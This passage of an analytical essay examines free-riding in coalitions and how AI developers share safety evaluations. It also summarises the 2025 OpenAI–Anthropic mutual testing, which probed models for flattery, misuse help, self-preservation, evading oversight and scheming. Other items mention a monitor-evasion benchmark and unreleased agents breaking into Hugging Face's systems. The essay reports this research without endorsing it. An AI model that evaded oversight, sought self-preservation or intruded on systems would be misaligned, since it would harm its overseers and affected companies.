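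Nordhaus warns that a climate club could endanger the trading system and says governments should accept that risk only if the climate benefits are clear. Governments could also use the club as an excuse for protectionism. In his model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even if it were the club's only member. A club that profits from tariffs is easy to start, but its founders may have little interest in admitting others.

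A single carbon price also raises a question of fairness, because it is harder on poorer countries. Nordhaus suggests exempting countries below some income level, but he rules out payments between members, arguing that they make coalitions unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the division, two of them can take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue endlessly. Montreal's payments avoided this problem, perhaps because they compensated poorer countries for particular costs and didn't divide up the whole gain.

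Current policies are much milder than Nordhaus's proposal. The Climate Club that the G7 governments founded in 2022 coordinates policy on cleaner industry but puts no tariff on outsiders. The European Union's border carbon charge applies to imports of certain goods, including steel, aluminium and cement, from 2026. The charge depends on the emissions from making the goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad.

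A border charge like this protects European producers from competitors that pay nothing for their emissions, but Nordhaus found that such charges do little to increase participation. They affect only the carbon in traded goods, and much of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. A country could also reduce the charge by cleaning up a few export factories without changing the rest of its economy. The evidence for Nordhaus's uniform tariff therefore still comes mainly from simulations.

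### What carries over to AI developers

A limit of three signatories matters less in a small group. In Barrett's model, a treaty among three countries achieves two-thirds of the possible gain from cooperation when there are four countries in total, but 12% when there are ten. In the evaluation example, the stable pair gains 54 of the possible 68. These figures don't apply to weakest-link problems, where a single non-signatory may endanger everyone.

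A small group does not guarantee full cooperation either. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, studied how many countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. He found that the number varies by problem, from fewer than three to 200 or more.

As the FAO report notes, companies, unlike countries, can sign contracts that national courts will enforce, although many governments prohibit cartel agreements. Developers in one country could bind themselves to a safety agreement if competition law allowed it. Developers in rival countries have no common court, so an agreement between them would be closer to a treaty.

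Barrett's coalitions are stable because members do less when somebody leaves, which is harder with safety tests than with pollution. A developer can't take back a test suite it has already published, so once two developers have contributed to the open pool, either could leave and keep using the other's suite. Members can threaten to withhold only future suites and updates, so an agreement that exchanges tests in stages should be more stable than one that publishes everything at the start.

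Battaglini and Harstad's argument might apply to such an agreement. If one developer refused, the others could sign for a year instead of five, and the prospect of new negotiations might discourage them from building better tests. This would hurt the developer that refused if it expected to benefit from those tests. But if developers can build useful tests quickly, the delay does little harm and the threat of a short agreement is weak, for the reason Eichner and Kollenbach give.

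A common test format could also play the role that cheap substitutes played in the Montreal Protocol. If it reduced the cost of contributing a suite from 11 to less than 2, each developer would contribute without any agreement, since even the fourth suite is worth 2 to its owner. Spending on making tests cheaper to share could therefore achieve more than spending on negotiation. It wouldn't help much if a developer's main loss from sharing were its competitive advantage.

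Penalties on non-signatories would work in the example too. A penalty of just over 7 for staying out would bring in a third developer, and one of just over 9 would bring in all four. Unlike payments from the coordinator, a penalty costs nothing once everyone has signed.

Developers can't impose tariffs, so the penalty for staying out would have to come from others, such as governments, large customers or suppliers of computing power. Governments can also place legal burdens on developers that refuse to sign an AI code. Nordhaus's tariff is credible partly because the countries that impose it gain from doing so. But a government that refuses to buy a non-signatory's model, or a supplier that refuses to sell it computing power, gives up something valuable, and gives up the most when the non-signatory is a leading developer.

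## Laboratory experiments on joining and contributing

The treaty models assume that a country signs if and only if it gains by signing. Economists have tested this assumption on students, who play for small sums and can join an agreement, refuse it or free-ride. The students often turn down agreements that would earn them more money, and many contribute without any agreement.

### Turning down an agreement of three

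In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put 88 students in Amsterdam into groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a student received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. Each point in the fund earned every student in the group 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. A student always earned more by contributing nothing, but all four earned more if everyone contributed everything than if no one contributed.

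Before contributing, the students said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members would have to contribute all 20 points. The volunteers then voted, and the organisation came into force only if every volunteer agreed. The members shared its running cost of 2 points. Everyone else could contribute as they liked.

| Members | Member's payoff (0.4 version) | Free-rider's payoff (0.4 version) | Member's payoff (0.65 version) | Free-rider's payoff (0.65 version) |
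|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

The standard prediction is that students will form the smallest organisation whose members each earn more than the 20 points they would get without one. This organisation has three members in the 0.4 version and two in the 0.65 version, and the remaining students free-ride, much as in Barrett's treaties.

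Most of the organisations that formed included all four students. In the 0.4 version, the students formed 95 organisations in 220 attempts, and 79 of them included everyone. In the 0.65 version they formed 132, of which 90 included everyone. When exactly three students volunteered, they formed an organisation only 23% of the time in the 0.4 version and 37% in the 0.65 version.

These low rates partly reflect the unanimity rule, because any one of the three volunteers could block the organisation. If volunteers had voted independently, individual approval rates of about 61% and 72% would have produced the same results. So most volunteers may have been willing to let the fourth student free-ride, but a large minority were not.

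The unanimity pact among the four developers looked fragile because, if the fourth refused, the other three would each have given up 9 by stopping. The experiment suggests that some people do stop, even when they lose a lot by doing so. In the 0.65 version, a volunteer who vetoed an organisation of three gave up as much as 18.3 points.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the vetoes by a dislike of unequal payoffs. In an organisation of three, the free-rider ends up 20.7 points ahead of each member in both versions. In the 0.4 version, a member gains 3.3 points from the organisation, so they would vote no if each point of the free-rider's lead bothered them as much as losing 0.16 points of their own. In the 0.65 version, each point would have to bother them as much as losing 0.89 points, which seems too much envy to explain a 63% rejection rate.

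The students also had a selfish reason to vote no, because the same four people would meet again. If a veto persuaded the fourth student to join from then on, each member would gain 13.2 points in every later round of the 0.65 version and recover the loss within two rounds. Developers would benefit less from this tactic. If the four developers exchanged new suites every year, three would lose 9 each by stopping for a year and gain only 2 each in every later year, so they would need five years to come out ahead.

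The experiment leaves out competition between companies, which could make a veto more likely. In the overlapping pool, a free-rider ends up 11 points ahead of each of the three contributors, who each gain 9 points from the pool. If the free-rider could use its lead to win their customers, and each contributor lost more than about 0.82 points for every point of that lead, all three would do better with no pool.

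The chance to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points out of 20 in the 0.4 version. In the 0.65 version, where students in the control groups were already generous, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an attempt to form an organisation failed in that version, students contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 among students who never had the option. A failed negotiation may therefore leave a group worse off than no negotiation, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

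In both versions, members contributed automatically once the organisation existed, so nobody could sign and then cheat. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let members break their commitments and pay for a third party to enforce them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) report in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that having members pay for enforcement reduced the average amount of the public good, contrary to the theory.

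Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, studied coalitions in which each player contributes everything or nothing. They found that coalitions were larger when the good was more valuable, whereas the theory predicts smaller ones because fewer members are needed to make contributing worthwhile. If developers behaved the same way, better tests would attract more signatories as well as more free-riders.

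### Asking for less, or letting members decide

The treaty models suggested that a less ambitious agreement could attract more members. Dannenberg and colleagues tested this with 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten that played ten rounds for money. If a student contributed q and the group contributed Q in total, the student earned

10Q − q²

The game is Barrett's model with different units. A selfish student acting alone contributes 5, while the group does best if everyone contributes 50. In one version, coalition members had to contribute the amount that was best for them jointly. This was 5 times the number of members, so in a coalition of three, each would contribute 15. In another version, they had to contribute only half that amount.

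In a third version, each member proposed a minimum contribution after seeing how many had joined, and the lowest proposal was binding on all members. Dannenberg and colleagues also tested this rule in groups where everyone had to join.

| Rule | Predicted members | Observed members | Predicted average contribution | Observed average contribution | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
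| No agreement | – | – | 5 | 12.3 | 21% |
| Full commitment | 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Half commitment | 6 | 3.2 | 11 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Lowest proposal binds members | 3 | 5.1 | 8 | 14.8 | 29% |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten | – | – | 50 | 22.1 | 47% |

With full commitment, the number of members was close to the prediction, and the agreement achieved little more than the students did without one. But students without an agreement contributed more than twice what selfish players would. Their average contribution fell from 15.7 in the first five rounds to 8.9 in the last five, while the average in groups with the full-commitment agreement fell only from 13.3 to 10.9. An agreement may therefore be worth more after early goodwill has worn off, an effect that short experiments will tend to miss.

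Halving the commitment should have doubled the membership, but slightly fewer students joined and each contributed less. This is evidence against the idea that a shallow treaty will attract enough extra members to make up for the smaller commitment.

It also casts doubt on the theory's apparent success in the full-commitment version. About a third of the students joined under both rules, although a fourth member would have lost 75 units by joining the full commitment and gained 50 by joining the half commitment. Students mostly repeated their own previous decision, and the size of the last coalition had no significant effect on whether they joined. The average of 3.5 may therefore be close to three by coincidence. The incentives were also tiny, because 50 units were worth €0.50 and only one of the ten rounds counted for payment.

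In the experiment in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), more students joined a coalition when its members could set the terms. Members could see how many students had stayed out before they committed, and any member could avoid being exploited by proposing a low minimum contribution. However, larger coalitions set less ambitious terms for their size, and students were less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. The paper describes this as a trade-off between participation and commitment.

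*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, qualified majorities and simple majorities as rules for choosing members' commitments. Changing the required majority altered how many joined and how much they contributed, but made no significant difference to total welfare.

For developers, these results favour inviting negotiation rather than starting with a finished text. But a lowest-proposal rule lets the most reluctant signatory set everyone's obligations. Even when the rule bound all ten students, and proposing the efficient contribution of 50 could never hurt a selfish student, only some groups reached that level. Orzen (2008) found that groups of four often reached full efficiency by the final round, so a small group of developers might do better.

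### Pledges and grades

Under the Paris Agreement, governments announce their own targets and then review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such a review changes behaviour. The 195 student participants played in groups of five, and nobody could opt out.

Each student had 20 chips, five worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe cost each student €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. A €1 chip contributed above the threshold returned €0.45 to the student who gave it and €2.25 to the group as a whole. Selfish students would contribute nothing and end with €14.50 each, including a fixed starting sum, while full cooperation would give each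 of them €24.

Each group chose a collective target, then each student pledged an amount, and the students contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In the groups with a review, students graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

The review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew they would be graded at the end. These groups contributed about 69 chips on average, compared with about 58 without a review, and the risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. Even this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.112), since there were only about ten groups of each kind.

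Students who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. If the same holds for AI developers, an ambitious safety pledge would be weak evidence of what a developer will do, though a refusal to pledge would be more informative.

One or two free-riders could greatly reduce a group's contributions. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of these included a student who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such students. Other members saw how little the free-riders had given and cut their own contributions in the second stage. Publishing each party's contributions can therefore lead others to free-ride, as well as shame those who already do.

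### Penalties that can start a trade war

Nordhaus's climate club depends on outsiders accepting its tariffs without retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. If outsiders do retaliate, a country that joins trades freely with other members and fights a trade war with everyone else, while a country that stays out fights a trade war with the members.

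For example, suppose there are five countries. Contributing to the public good costs each country 3 more than it gets back, and free trade with one partner is worth 3 more than a trade war with it. A country that expects two of the other four to join will have two free-trade partners whether or not it joins, so it saves 3 by staying out. If it expects three to join, joining gives it three partners instead of one, which is worth 6, twice the net cost of contributing.

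If free trade with a partner were worth only 1 more than a trade war, a country would join only if it expected all four others to do so. In both cases, everyone staying out is also an equilibrium. Retaliation makes joining a risk that depends on what others do, and smaller gains from trade increase that risk.

In one experiment, groups voted on whether to link trade to the public good. Under a unilateral rule, one vote was enough to make everyone play the linked game. Under a multilateral rule, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it that joining became worthwhile for the rest. Groups tried linkage more often under the unilateral rule but coordinated less reliably. Overall, they did better under the multilateral rule, especially when the gains from trade were small relative to those from the public good.

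The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade restrictions with a minimum number of members. A government that wanted to penalise developers for staying out of a safety agreement could likewise wait until enough other governments had committed to do the same. Waiting would matter most if the developers' home governments were likely to retaliate.

### What people infer from a secret offer

The experiments described so far make the rules public to every player. Researchers have rarely tested confidential contracts for public goods. The closest evidence comes from experiments on supply contracts, where extra trades harm other signatories instead of helping them.

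In Martin, Normann and Snyder's *Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets* (2001), one student acted as a supplier and two as competing firms that bought from it. The supplier could largely hold sales down to the most profitable level when its offers were public, but it offered more when they were secret, as Segal's supplier example predicts.

The buyers didn't all seem to interpret surprise offers in the same way. Martin and colleagues infer, indirectly from how people behaved, that some buyers held passive beliefs and others symmetric ones. Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018) also tested supply contracts, in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*. They found that a rule that picks the outcome supported by the widest range of beliefs predicted behaviour better than passive, symmetric or wary beliefs did.

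A mixture of beliefs would weaken the case for secrecy in the overlapping pool but probably wouldn't remove it. Suppose the developers expect the coordinator to buy only one suite, and it secretly offers 5 for a second. A developer that thinks everyone received the same offer and will accept it wants 9, so it refuses. But the coordinator needs only one of the three remaining developers to hold passive beliefs. If each independently does so with probability one-half, the chance that at least one accepts is seven in eight.

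Talking can change the result as much as publishing the terms. In *Communication in Vertical Markets* (2017), Möllers, Normann and Snyder let the supplier chat with the two firms. Without chat, the supplier offered close to the quantity predicted under passive beliefs. Private chats with each firm moved that quantity about halfway to the most profitable level, and an open chat among the supplier and both firms moved it all the way. The firms captured the gains from the open chat, rather than the supplier.

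Talking helped these participants restrict supply at their customers' expense. In a pool of overlapping tests, open conversation might similarly help the coordinator keep its promise to buy only one suite. But the developers could also use the conversation to propose a larger pool, so the supply experiments can't show what would happen.

### Contracts that hurt those who refuse

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested exclusive-dealing contracts, in which a seller pays buyers not to buy from a new competitor. If enough buyers sign, the competitor can't enter profitably, and even buyers that refused lose the benefit of competition. Buyers would do best if they all refused, but each has reason to sign if it expects others to.

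When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, it could keep the newcomer out if the buyers failed to coordinate. Letting the buyers talk to one another before deciding reduced exclusion and forced the seller to make better offers, even though nothing they said was binding.

When the seller could treat buyers differently, it made divide-and-conquer offers more often to buyers that could talk to each other, and exclusion rose again. Developers facing a worthless safety certificate would therefore be best protected if they could discuss it with each other and the seller had to give them all the same terms, though competition law may make that discussion difficult.

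### Software agents that sign contracts

Computer scientists have begun to study agreements among AI systems. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used reinforcement learning, which trains software agents through rewards, in games that included a prisoner's dilemma, a public good and simulated pollution control. Before playing, one agent could propose a binding contract that moved rewards between agents depending on their behaviour.

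With a rich enough set of possible contracts and full information, every equilibrium is provably efficient, and the agents in the experiments learned to cooperate. But a proposed contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. If one refuses, everyone returns to the original game, so the agent that refused can't free-ride on a contract among the rest. This is another unanimity pact, in which the rules automatically carry out the threat to abandon the contract.

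In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), language models played a repeated public-goods game in which they could choose between a group with punishments and one without. Some models sustained high cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often cooperated poorly. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

The game is also based on research in which players have little temptation to stay outside an agreement and enjoy its benefits. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that in the human version, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), players can't free-ride on others who join the group that allows punishment. A closer test of the evaluation pool would let a language model refuse to sign and still use everything the signatories contributed.

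## How AI developers share safety evaluations

AI developers already share safety work in two ways, which differ in whether companies that don't take part can see it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel that only its members can use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, so companies that had done none of the work could read them too.

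### A private channel for six companies

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members when he testified to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), so Mistral, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were still not members.

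Members can share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. They can also share information about threats (who tries to break into or manipulate models, and how) and about what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, attack computer systems or act without human control.

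Evaluation suites aren't a separate category in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but members may use what they receive to improve their own tests. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists this as one of nine permitted uses, all of which concern safety or security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and computer security questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. These datasets are the nearest real equivalent to the closed evaluation pool.

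The Forum has published only summaries of the agreement. They describe the sharing as voluntary but don't give the number of reports, name the contributors or cover what happens to a member that reads the reports without contributing any. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its member firms, but outsiders can't check this. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a working jailbreak is a set of instructions for misusing a model. But the Forum could publish the number of members that contributed without revealing anything dangerous.

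### Catching companies that copy models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three developers were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation, which means training one model on a more advanced model's answers. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but the three developers were looking for users, especially in China, who extracted answers in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part and pointed to a memo in which it had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work.

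The members have a much stronger commercial reason to share this information than to share safety tests. According to a person familiar with US officials' estimates, unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. A developer that learns how a copier disguises its accounts can protect its own sales. The members also have a safety reason to share, because copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. But if the companies cooperate successfully against copiers, that would be weak evidence that they will share tests that bring in no revenue.

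This cooperation can also harm companies outside the Forum. If the members shut out a copier, it may turn to a developer that hasn't received the warning. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack might do the same once all the members have fixed a jailbreak. This gives outsiders more reason to join, much as the worthless certificates did in the earlier example. The members' gain also overstates the benefit to everyone, because some of the misuse has moved to other companies. Nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse moves this way.

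### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, without having to hand over the tests. Each company relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August.

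| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, helping with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions when they conflict, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
| Better results | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall | Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users' requests conflicted with system instructions |
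| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, bombs and spyware | Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |

The results are not a reliable ranking, and neither company presents them as one. Bowman and colleagues used one version of Claude to hold long conversations with each model and another to score them. They had designed their software for Claude, and in about 6% of conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused prompts that its testers had written to defeat particular models, so Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts didn't expose.

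The exercise was more useful for finding problems a company might not have looked for. OpenAI welcomed scenarios outside its usual research, such as those testing whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of every test worth running. If they are right, the two companies' tests overlap less than the suites in the main four-developer example, which would make sharing more valuable.

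OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second round of testing each other's models. Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports terms that would have let each company test the other's commercial models if it kept none of the other's data. A Korean report by SBS News, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, places the talks in early 2026 and describes a legally binding contract. It is unclear whether the two companies concluded that contract before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and by December 2026 neither was known to have published a second set of findings.

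Even a completed deal would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it applied only to models already on sale. Testing before release would prevent more harm, but a developer would have to show its rival an unreleased product.

### Who benefits from each arrangement

A developer outside the Forum doesn't receive the jailbreaks or evaluation datasets that members share, which gives it a reason to join. However, joining doesn't guarantee that it will contribute. If the agreement lets each company decide what to share, a member can free-ride as easily as an outsider could if the pool were open.

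The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 were useful to many people who hadn't contributed to the work and owed nothing in return. Other developers learned what kinds of failure to look for in their own models, and customers and governments learned about weaknesses in widely used products.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own models tested by a skilled rival, a benefit that readers of the published results didn't get. If Anthropic had refused to test OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have had little reason to test Anthropic's. Mutual testing therefore suffers less from free-riding than publication does, although this exchange doesn't reward the extra work of publishing.

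Reciprocal testing is hard to extend to a whole industry. If each of the Forum's six members tested every other member's models, they would need to run 30 sets of tests, and a small developer might have little to offer a large one in return. Bowman and colleagues found it demanding to coordinate with even one partner, partly because they weren't used to the other company's models. They expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, and think releasing test materials for anyone to use is more practical.

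Anthropic has released some of its materials, including a benchmark that measures how well models can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. No company in the four-developer example would publish a suite alone. A real company might, because it may also gain influence over how others test, a better reputation or easier recruitment, and because its staff may care about safety for its own sake. These reasons would have to be stronger to justify publishing tests that overlap with those already available, so voluntary publication may stop early.

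### Why withholding tests is a weak threat

The closed pool worked in the earlier example because a developer that refused to join got nothing. The threat of exclusion is hard to maintain if one developer's accident hurts the rest.

Suppose three of the four developers have formed a closed pool and the fourth has refused to join. Without the pool's tests, the fourth developer is more likely to release a dangerous model. This risk lowers every developer's payoff by an average of 3, so each member gets 6 instead of 9. If the members gave the fourth developer their tests and it used them, the risk would disappear, each member would get 9 again, and the fourth would get 20.

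The members would therefore want to give the fourth developer the tests even after it refused to join. If it expects them to do so, it will refuse, because joining would bring it only 11. If the members could commit to withholding the tests, the fourth developer would get −3 by refusing, so it would join. Even without such a commitment, they might withhold the tests if sharing them with a rival would cost each member more than 3 in lost business. The threat of exclusion would then be credible, but a model would go untested whenever a developer refused to join.

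The Forum plans to try sharing safety evaluations with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. This plan is consistent with members worrying about accidents at those companies, although the Forum may also want them to contribute. Wider access would reduce the danger from untested models, but it would also weaken the incentive to join the Forum.

Members of the pool could warn every developer about a flaw that might cause a catastrophe, while reserving full test suites for companies that contribute their own. An outsider would then avoid the worst accidents without getting everything the pool offers. A declaration announced in Paris in November 2026 divides information in a similar way. Its signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews'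 *International security of the AI* (2026). The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

However, giving a company safety tests doesn't ensure that it will use them. The company would have to run the tests, fix any problems they reveal and perhaps delay a profitable release. Neither the Forum's published summaries nor the 2025 exercise includes an obligation to do this.

### What a secret exemption would do

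No known study covers the terms of these two arrangements, so the effect of hidden terms has to be inferred from the contracting models. The Forum's members presumably know the text they all signed, though outsiders don't, but they might not know about a separate promise to one of them.

The coordinator of the closed pool charges each developer 11 to join. Suppose it can also secretly let one developer use the pool without contributing a suite. Access to the other three suites is worth 20 to that developer, so it will pay 20, which is 9 more than before. The coordinator loses its gain of 6 from the missing suite but is still 3 ahead. The other developers each lose 2 because they paid for a pool of four suites and received three.

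Developers that foresee such exemptions will pay less to join. An exemption saves the building cost of 11 and costs the coordinator 6, so it is profitable only if the missing suite is worth less than 5 to the exempted developer. The first two suites are each worth at least 5, but the third and fourth add only 4 and 2, so under passive beliefs the pool ends up with two suites and a surplus of 54. The coordinator would do better if it published its terms and gave up the power to grant exemptions.

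There is no evidence that the Forum has exempted anyone, and as a non-profit it has no obvious wish to sell exemptions. It might still be tempted to excuse a prominent member that threatened to leave. Before sharing its best material, a developer would want to know whether its rivals have to contribute, how quickly they must report a discovery, which of their employees can read what they receive, and whether two members have a separate agreement to share more with each other.

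Secret terms raised total surplus in the open pool of overlapping tests, but they can't raise it in a closed pool, where published terms already produce all four suites. Members of a closed pool therefore have good reason to disclose their terms to one another while keeping the tests secret. A deal between two companies is simpler because each can see everything the other has promised.

### Giving away secrets and losing face

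Like safety tests, a report of a dangerous ability can help a rival build a more capable model, because it shows that the ability is within reach. The Forum's rules limit what recipients may do with such information, but compliance is hard to observe. For example, if a company uses a report to create training data that corrects a safety problem, its rivals can't easily tell whether the report also helped the company's product teams.

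Mutual testing raises a similar problem because it gives each company thousands of answers from a rival's model, which could be used to copy it. This may be why the proposal for a second round barred each company from keeping the other's data. In the first round, Bowman and colleagues couldn't use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Developers hide this text partly to stop others from training on it. Hiding it also makes safety testing harder, since the reasoning might show whether a model misbehaved deliberately or by mistake.

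Publication can also damage a company's reputation. In an exercise that both companies agreed to, Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's most widely used models would help simulated users plan attacks, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer a large share of factual questions. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, which reduced the chance of serious misunderstandings but also let each company object.

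The findings probably did little damage to either company. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when they appeared, and both companies could point to improvements in newer models. Equally frank findings about a model would be harder to publish just before its launch. Companies with the worst models also have the most reason to decline to take part, so the rest of the industry's models may be more flawed than the volunteers' models.

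A neutral tester could reduce both problems, because rivals wouldn't need direct access to one another's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies are also considering whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

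How far such a body can prevent free-riding depends on powers its founders haven't set out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, even though Meta signed the Forum's agreement. These positions are compatible because a company can receive warnings through the Forum without letting anyone else decide how it tests its models. Meta's signature is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a more demanding agreement.

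### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by their effects. Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's sales, so it should carry little legal risk. A promise to delay a model until it passes a shared test is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Reports on capabilities of concern fall in between, because a developer that describes what its unreleased model can do also gives competitors information about a future product.

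The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of the agreement and its legal protections. Even so, Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. Large developers can afford lawyers to work through such questions, but smaller ones may decide that joining isn't worth the trouble.

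Company leaders disagree about how much the law limits cooperation on safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both could be right if Altman meant testing and Amodei meant agreements about the pace of development.

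In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. No court has yet tested their claims, but the lawsuit could discourage developers from sharing safety evaluations, since plaintiffs might portray a meeting about tests as an opportunity to coordinate release dates.

A developer that wants to protect its competitive position can also blame antitrust law for sharing less, and outsiders can't tell which concern matters more. An antitrust waiver would remove both the legal risk and the excuse, so how much companies shared afterward would reveal something about their motives. Cybersecurity offers a rough version of this experiment.

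### What happened with cyber-threat sharing

In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. In 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits for sharing such information. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for exchanging the information automatically.

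The resulting system, Automated Indicator Sharing, distributes technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Joining is free, and participants can receive this information without supplying any, so the system is close to an open pool. The law has removed much of the risk of contributing but added no reward.

The department's inspector general audited the system several times. A 2020 audit found that the system had more participants and more information, but that the information's quality had improved little, partly because few participants contributed. A 2024 audit found that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the volume of shared information had dropped by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised the lack of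 a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

These audits suggest that legal protection isn't enough to make companies share. Free-riding may not have been the only reason they held back. Some participants may have had nothing new to report, and others may have found the system hard to use or preferred private groups whose members they knew. The loss of one agency also shows that a pool with many members can be fragile if it depends on a few large contributors.

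The Forum has some advantages over the government's system. Its six members all run large AI models and discover jailbreaks in their own work, so they have more to contribute than a typical company in a cyber-threat network. In a group of six, members can also notice when one of them never contributes, and share less with it in response. However, each member competes directly with several of the others, unlike a bank and a hospital that exchange warnings about hackers.

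The Forum could require members to contribute before they can read what others have shared, but a member could satisfy that rule with trivial reports. The Forum would learn more by asking recipients which reports led them to change a model or a safeguard. It could then publish how many members had supplied at least one such report.

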